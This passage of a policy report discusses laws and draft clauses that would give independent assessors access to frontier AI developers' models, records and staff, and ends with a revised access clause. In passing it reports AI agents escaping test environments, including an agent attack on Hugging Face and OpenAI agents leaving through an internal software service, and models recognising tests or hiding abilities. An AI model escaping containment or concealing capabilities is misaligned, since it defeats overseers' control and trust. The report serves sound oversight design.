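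| California SB 813 | Enacted | A state agency convenes working groups to set standards and procedures for IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law |

None of the state laws yet gives customers a reliable way to judge an auditor's quality. Virginia has ordered a study, which could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027. California's register will list who offers audits, but registration will be little evidence of an auditor's skill until the working groups have produced standards and the state applies them.

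The text of the FRONTIER Act from the US House of Representatives is more specific. An applicant would submit its testing methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new technology. It would also have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, so a stake held by a competitor of the developer being tested could count against it. The regulations would have to set out how an organisation can be independent of an industry that pays its fees.

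An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if a model it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk. The last ground would not apply if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to report faults, but it may also tempt them to fill their reports with recommendations so they can later say they gave a warning.

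The bill's main weakness is that developers would still choose their own IVOs. Gujarat's auditors were also certified, but plants could still shop for a lenient one. The government could order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, like a back-check, but the bill doesn't require it to check any minimum share of reports. Congress's audit office would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs and threats to their independence, which would give lawmakers a chance to notice if the market was failing.

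The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and the victims would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might refuse to assess a model that could do a billion dollars of damage. But the Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts as an example of what keeps such firms careful. An IVO that made a careless mistake would risk its licence and reputation, but not a ruinous claim for catastrophe damages.

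Licensing testers may also help them get access. The European think tank interface argues that a clear accreditation scheme that protects commercial secrets would make developers more confident about sharing information with evaluators.

### Conditions for effective assessment

Even independent experts can do little good if the law gives them the wrong task. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns of three ways a badly designed system could fail, each of which implies a condition for a good one:

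- assessors must examine the most consequential ways in which risks arise;
- they must consider the harms that affect people most;
- the system must not protect AI companies more than it protects people.

The center's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on the first condition for catastrophic risks, because IVOs would examine internal use, governance and safeguards as well as finished models. It does poorly on the second by design, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only very large single incidents. An IVO could therefore approve a company whose chatbot harmed thousands of users one at a time. California's audits of companion chatbots address some of the harms that this definition excludes. Whether the audits meet the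 third condition depends partly on how companies use a favourable report. If an audit covers only whether a company followed its framework, customers may mistake a pass for a finding that its products are safe.

### The developer, the regulator and the public

The developer needs to see the findings to fix the faults, and it can correct factual errors in a draft. But the managers who receive a report may be the people it criticises. The White House accord therefore calls for an independent committee of the board to receive reports from internal and external auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with the board, so that managers cannot soften the message first. A board still represents the company and may accept risks that fall mainly on other people.

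A regulator can act on the public's behalf only if it knows what the tester found. In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, and pollution fell. An audit can work without the public reading every detail if a competent authority reads the findings and is willing to impose penalties.

Publication matters more when no such authority exists or it might fail to act. It also lets other experts find mistakes. METR's criticism of the follow-up to Anthropic's staff survey, for example, relied on answers that Anthropic had published. Published reports expose testers to criticism, so a firm that repeatedly approves unsafe products may lose its reputation. Other developers can learn from the reported faults, and customers can see whether an audit covered the product they use.

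Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about flaws that haven't been fixed. Companies may also be more candid in private. For example, Anthropic might have been slower to tell METR about the problems in its experiments if every answer became public.

These are good reasons to withhold particular facts, but much weaker reasons to withhold a tester's overall verdict, the limits on its access or the rules it applied. In September 2026, ARI (2026) sent President Trump a coalition letter urging the administration to publish the federal government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. An outsider who doesn't know the rules of a review cannot tell what passing it means, and most of those rules could probably be published without revealing any company's secrets.

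### Redaction with reasons

Redaction lets a regulator read the full report while the public reads most of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public version of an IVO's report could omit material only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, a developer's risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. It would have to describe and justify any omissions.

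A useful justification for a redaction is specific. "Removed for security" gives readers almost no information. A better note would explain that the missing paragraph describes a way past the biology filter, that the company is still repairing the filter, and that the tester considers it inadequate. The tester's view matters most, because without it a company could remove the evidence and leave readers with a misleadingly favourable report. The bill does not require the tester to say whether the redactions change readers' impression.

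The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms is worryingly broad, since almost any criticism of a safeguard reveals something about it. The bill partly addresses this by letting the federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, ask the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review a redaction. The Under Secretary could read the original and would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified. Journalists, researchers and the IVO would have no right to start a review, and the bill exempts the reports that the government holds from freedom of information requests.

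The AI Evaluator Forum proposes a time limit on the redaction process. Limiting how long redactions last would also help. A company has a strong case for hiding a flaw for a month while it repairs its filter, but that case is usually much weaker three years later.

Companies differ greatly in what they publish when the law requires little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the same companies hadn't necessarily become more secretive. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. A high score doesn't mean that a model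 is safe. But IBM's result shows that a large company can publish far more than most do, although IBM may have fewer secrets to protect than the developers of the most capable models.

A modest disclosure rule could at least show which companies have had outside scrutiny. *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a proposal by the accounting firm PwC that companies must either disclose third-party assurance or state that nobody has done any accountability work. PwC sells assurance, so it would benefit from any demand the rule created. The rule would reveal few secrets, but a company could satisfy it with a weak audit unless it also had to name the auditor and describe the audit's scope and the auditor's access.

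## Writing an access requirement that works

California may be the next government to write an access requirement. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's office recommended mandatory independent testing during the training, development and deployment of AI models (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

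*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check what the companies disclose. The study calls the law a critical first step but says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services.

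SB 53 gives outsiders no right to see a company's records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

### The developer's framework or an outside standard

An audit against the developer's own framework can start immediately, because the requirements already exist. Those requirements can also fit the developer's products better than a general rule would. But a developer can make its audit easier by weakening its framework.

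An outside standard prevents this and lets readers compare companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) adds that assessment against a defined standard can give people a highly compelling reason to take specific actions, such as making repairs or deciding on market access. But a badly chosen standard would mislead every assessor at once, and for many risks nobody yet knows where to set the threshold. Newsom's office wants California to set baseline standards for all AI companies.

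A drafter can use both an outside standard and the company's own framework. The outside standard could be a short list of minimum requirements that assessors can check now, such as requiring every developer to test a helpful-only version before release and to set a numerical target for each safeguard. The framework would cover the rest, and the assessor could report that it was inadequate even if the company had followed it. An earlier version of a California bill also had two levels. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a commission would have written minimum standards based on the state's legal requirements and advanced standards based on emerging best practice.

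### General words or a list

The existing texts define access in quite different ways.

| Rules | Who gets access | What they may see | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission and experts it appoints | Whatever suits the evaluation, possibly including weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
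| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | All materials "reasonably necessary" | None expressly stated |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A licensed assessor the developer hires | "Materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary | Up to $1 million a day |

General wording covers evidence that nobody anticipated and allows for differences between models, which can be large. When Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies from the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.78 on the Mistral model and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. A legislature that had studied only Gemma might have concluded that auditors had little need for access to a model's internals.

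If a requirement uses only general words, a developer and an assessor may disagree about what is necessary, and the dispute could outlast the audit. A list avoids many of these disputes, but a developer can treat it as complete, and it will omit types of evidence that become important later. The best solution is a general duty followed by a list that starts with "including at least".

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could negotiate with companies for more queries or computing power to make up for less access to the model. In their experiments, more conversations could make up for not seeing the model's internal activity for Mistral, but not on average across the four models. A clause can allow such substitutes, but the assessor should judge whether a substitute is good enough.

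The clause should also deal with legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. The law firm Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and advises developers to review the role of privilege in audits. A company could try to withhold test results by having its lawyers commission the tests. The clause should state that factual records, such as scores and logs, stay open to the assessor no matter who commissioned the tests.

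### A yearly date or a trigger

A yearly audit is easy to plan and works well for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. It works poorly for models, because a company that releases one every two months will release about six between audits, and some may be out of use before an auditor sees them.

Triggers tied to events follow the risk more closely. Cooley reports that Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. A drafter who chooses deployment as the trigger has to define the term carefully. The enrolled text of Illinois's SB 315 excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for research, development or evaluation from its definition of "deploy". That is sensible for most purposes, because otherwise sending a model to a tester would count as deploying it. But an audit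 that started only at deployment would miss dangers that arise earlier.

An assessment before release also needs a time limit, or an understaffed assessor could delay a product for months. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a federal proposal for a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the government's AI testing centre. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would bind developers only when the centre had enough staff and tools to finish on time. A developer could also use up the time by answering requests slowly. To prevent that, the time limit should start only when the assessor has the required access.

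### Security limits and records

If a law permits "security protocols" without further conditions, a developer can choose one that makes the test impossible. The law should let the developer decide how to provide access securely, as long as the assessor can still carry out the test.

A right to see records is of little use if the developer has deleted them. Illinois requires developers to keep their audit reports, but an investigator would also need the underlying test results to check an auditor's conclusion.

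At a minimum, a developer should keep:

- all results of safety tests, including unfavourable ones, and the settings that produced them;
- every version of its framework;
- release decisions, with the evidence and any objections;
- logs of agents that run inside the company;
- a cryptographic hash of each model version and its safeguards.

Privacy is a good reason to delete customers' conversations sooner than these internal records. Keeping the internal records for three years would be a reasonable starting point, although no study shows that this is the right period.

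### What follows a refusal

The mildest response to a refusal is for the assessor to report it. This informs readers and is easy to enforce, but a company may accept the embarrassment of a reported refusal to keep the assessor from discovering something worse.

Fines are a stronger deterrent when they exceed what a company gains by breaking the rules. A company that gains more than $1 million a day by releasing a model a month early could pay the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine and still profit. A fine based on turnover is harder to treat as a business expense.

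The strongest response is to stop the release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator in the federal proposal could not do this. Giving a private assessor that power would be risky, since the assessor might make mistakes or have a grudge against the company. A regulator should decide whether to stop a release, and the company should be able to appeal.

### Who updates the technical detail

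Legislatures are too slow to keep a list of access methods up to date. California already has an agency help with part of this job. According to the National Law Review, the state's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year and may recommend changes. Those recommendations have no effect until they are adopted. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" current.

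A government body can come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to one of its offices. An industry body would have better technical knowledge but an obvious conflict of interest. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating such a body.

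Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This is a good compromise if developers can't control appointments to the nonprofit. The legislature would still write the duty, the penalties and the limits on the nonprofit's power into law.

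### A first draft

A drafter who wanted a short clause might write this:

> 1. Every year, and before it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must give its assessor timely access to the models, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary to judge whether the developer meets the minimum standard and its own framework. The access must include at least the items in the schedule.
> 2. The developer may impose security measures that protect trade secrets or public safety.
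> 3. The developer must keep the records in the schedule for three years.
> 4. If the developer refuses access, the assessor must report the refusal and the regulator may fine the developer.

The schedule would contain the technical details, such as the kinds of model access and the records to keep. The draft is broader than the Illinois wording because it covers staff and systems, but it still fails in each of the following cases.

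### A developer refuses inspection of the weights

Suppose a company claims that its closed model is below a threshold for hacking ability. The assessor asks for a copy of the weights, and the company refuses because someone might steal them from the assessor. The draft doesn't settle whether this is a security measure under paragraph 2, as the company can claim, or a punishable refusal under paragraph 4, as the assessor can claim.

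On these facts the company should be able to withhold the copy, since the assessor can do the fine-tuning it needs on the company's servers. If the company also refuses supervised fine-tuning, it should lose, because the assessor could not test the claim properly.

An access requirement has to specify the evidence an assessor needs separately from the method of getting it. The company should have to offer a secure method that allows the necessary tests. If the assessor thinks the method is inadequate, a regulator should settle the dispute quickly, and the company should have to show why a less restrictive method would be unsafe. If the regulator agrees that no safe method exists, as may occasionally happen, the company should pay no fine, but the assessor should not give a favourable verdict on the claim being tested.

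### A model stays inside the company

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never released to the public, so a requirement triggered by release would not have applied to it. The yearly assessment might have missed it too. The agents' first file appeared on the shared service 82 days before the attack began, and an assessment held on a random day of the year would have had about a 22% chance of falling in that period.

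A better trigger is the first time a model runs as an agent with some connection to systems outside its test environment. The connection may be indirect. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out through an internal service for installing software. Requiring a full assessment before every such experiment would halt much research. The developer could instead notify the assessor on the first day, and the assessor would then have 30 days to examine the containment, monitoring and logs.

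The word "large" is also a problem. If it were defined by revenue, the clause would exempt a laboratory that sells nothing. The clause should apply to anyone who trains or substantially modifies a model above the computing threshold.

### A model changes every week

A company that updates its model every week produces 52 versions a year. Testing each for 20 business days would take 1,040 business days, enough to keep four teams busy all year. Each version would also be about four weeks out of date by the end of its test.

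The first draft avoids this burden only because a weekly update may not count as a new model, which means that small updates could add up to a large change that no one tests. Suppose the model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and each update adds one percentage point. After 20 weeks, the model would reach a 60% threshold without anyone having tested it again.

The assessor should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully examined, not with the previous week's. A short automated test can do this if it has enough tasks. Suppose a measured rise of ten percentage points triggers a full assessment, but the model's true success rate stays at 40%. If each version is tested on a random sample of 50 tasks, chance alone will produce a false alarm in about 18% of comparisons. With 400 tasks, the figure falls to about 0.2%. The assessor should keep the tasks private so that the developer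 cannot train the model on them.

Some changes, such as new permissions or weaker filters, should trigger an assessment whatever the model's score, because a model may hide its ability. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that findings include the conditions under which they remain valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### The revised clause

> 1. Anyone who trains or substantially modifies a frontier model must give an independent assessor timely access to the models, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary to judge whether the developer meets the minimum standard and its own framework. This includes at least the items in the schedule. The assessor may see factual records even if lawyers commissioned them.
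> 2. The assessor examines the developer every year. It examines each model before public release and after a major change, within 20 business days of receiving the access listed in the schedule. The regulator may extend this period once.
> 3. When a model first runs as an agent with a direct or indirect connection outside its test environment, the developer notifies the assessor that day. The assessor examines the containment, monitoring and logs within 30 days.
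> 4. The developer runs the assessor's short test on every version. A change is major if it exceeds a limit in the schedule, measured from the last version that the assessor fully examined. An earlier favourable verdict does not cover the changed model.
> 5. The developer may choose a secure method of access that still allows the necessary tests. If the assessor objects, the regulator decides within 10 business days, and the developer must show that a less restrictive method would be unsafe.
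> 6. The developer keeps the records listed in the schedule for at least three years, in a form that its models cannot alter. After a serious incident, it keeps all related records until the regulator allows it to delete them.
> 7. The assessor reports every material limit on its access and gives no favourable verdict on a claim it could not test. If the developer refuses access without justification, the regulator may fine it a share of its turnover and suspend the model's release or internal use.
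> 8. The standards body reviews the schedule every year and publishes its reasons for any change.

This version handles the three cases better, but it can't prevent a model from escaping on its first day. To prevent that, the minimum standard would have to require adequate containment before an agent runs. The clause also relies on a regulator with enough specialists to settle a technical dispute in ten business days, and few governments have one.

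### Objections to mandatory access

Critics object that no agreed standard exists to audit against, and they are largely right about the most difficult questions. According to Cooley, Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but the AI industry has barely begun to develop them. Definitions can also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has called on countries and leading AI companies to create standards committees.

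An assessor can still check many claims without a general standard of safety, such as whether an officer approved a release or whether a company's filters meet its stated target. There is also more agreement about developers' basic duties than about thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills and foreign laws repeatedly require developers to write a safety framework, publish it and assess risks. The lack of a general standard is a good reason to limit what an assessor may conclude, but it does not justify withholding the evidence that standards bodies need.

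Others fear that a mandate would lock in immature methods. Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, a 2024 bill that included mandatory third-party audits. According to Lawfare, he considered the bill out of step with the pace of technological change. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluation methods and tools to develop in parallel with longer-term standards. The concern is reasonable, because a 2024 law that required only black-box tests would have become less useful as models got better at recognising tests. The revised clause reduces this risk by requiring access to evidence and leaving the methods to the assessor and the schedule. By November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from test environments, Newsom was recommending mandatory independent oversight.

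The cost objection is weaker for frontier developers than for ordinary software companies. Training a model to the legal threshold of 10^26 calculations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours on the hardware assumed earlier, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000–$600,000, less than half a percent of the training cost. Deeper investigations cost more. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 in AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for.

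Large companies would still bear the fixed costs more easily, especially if every state wrote a different clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. States could reduce the costs further by accepting one another's assessments. A small laboratory that modifies an open-weight frontier model might need a subsidy, because the clause would cover it even though it hadn't paid for the original training.

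The hardest problem to solve through the wording of a law is that customers may take an audit's narrow verdict as proof of safety. The law could forbid a company to advertise a verdict without stating what the assessor examined and when the verdict expires. Some customers would ignore those details, but without an audit they would have to rely on the company's own claims, which can be just as reassuring and have had less scrutiny.

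Voluntary agreements can adapt faster than legislation. Experts soon began setting conditions for the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered to host, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Federal legislation has moved more slowly. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

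The companies also control the terms of what they volunteer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face inquiry was the only outside investigation of the attack and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They add that the attack did not trigger California's duty to report incidents, so without OpenAI's consent there might have been no outside investigation. A legal minimum would leave companies free to offer evaluators more, and to try new forms of access before the standards body adds them to the schedule.
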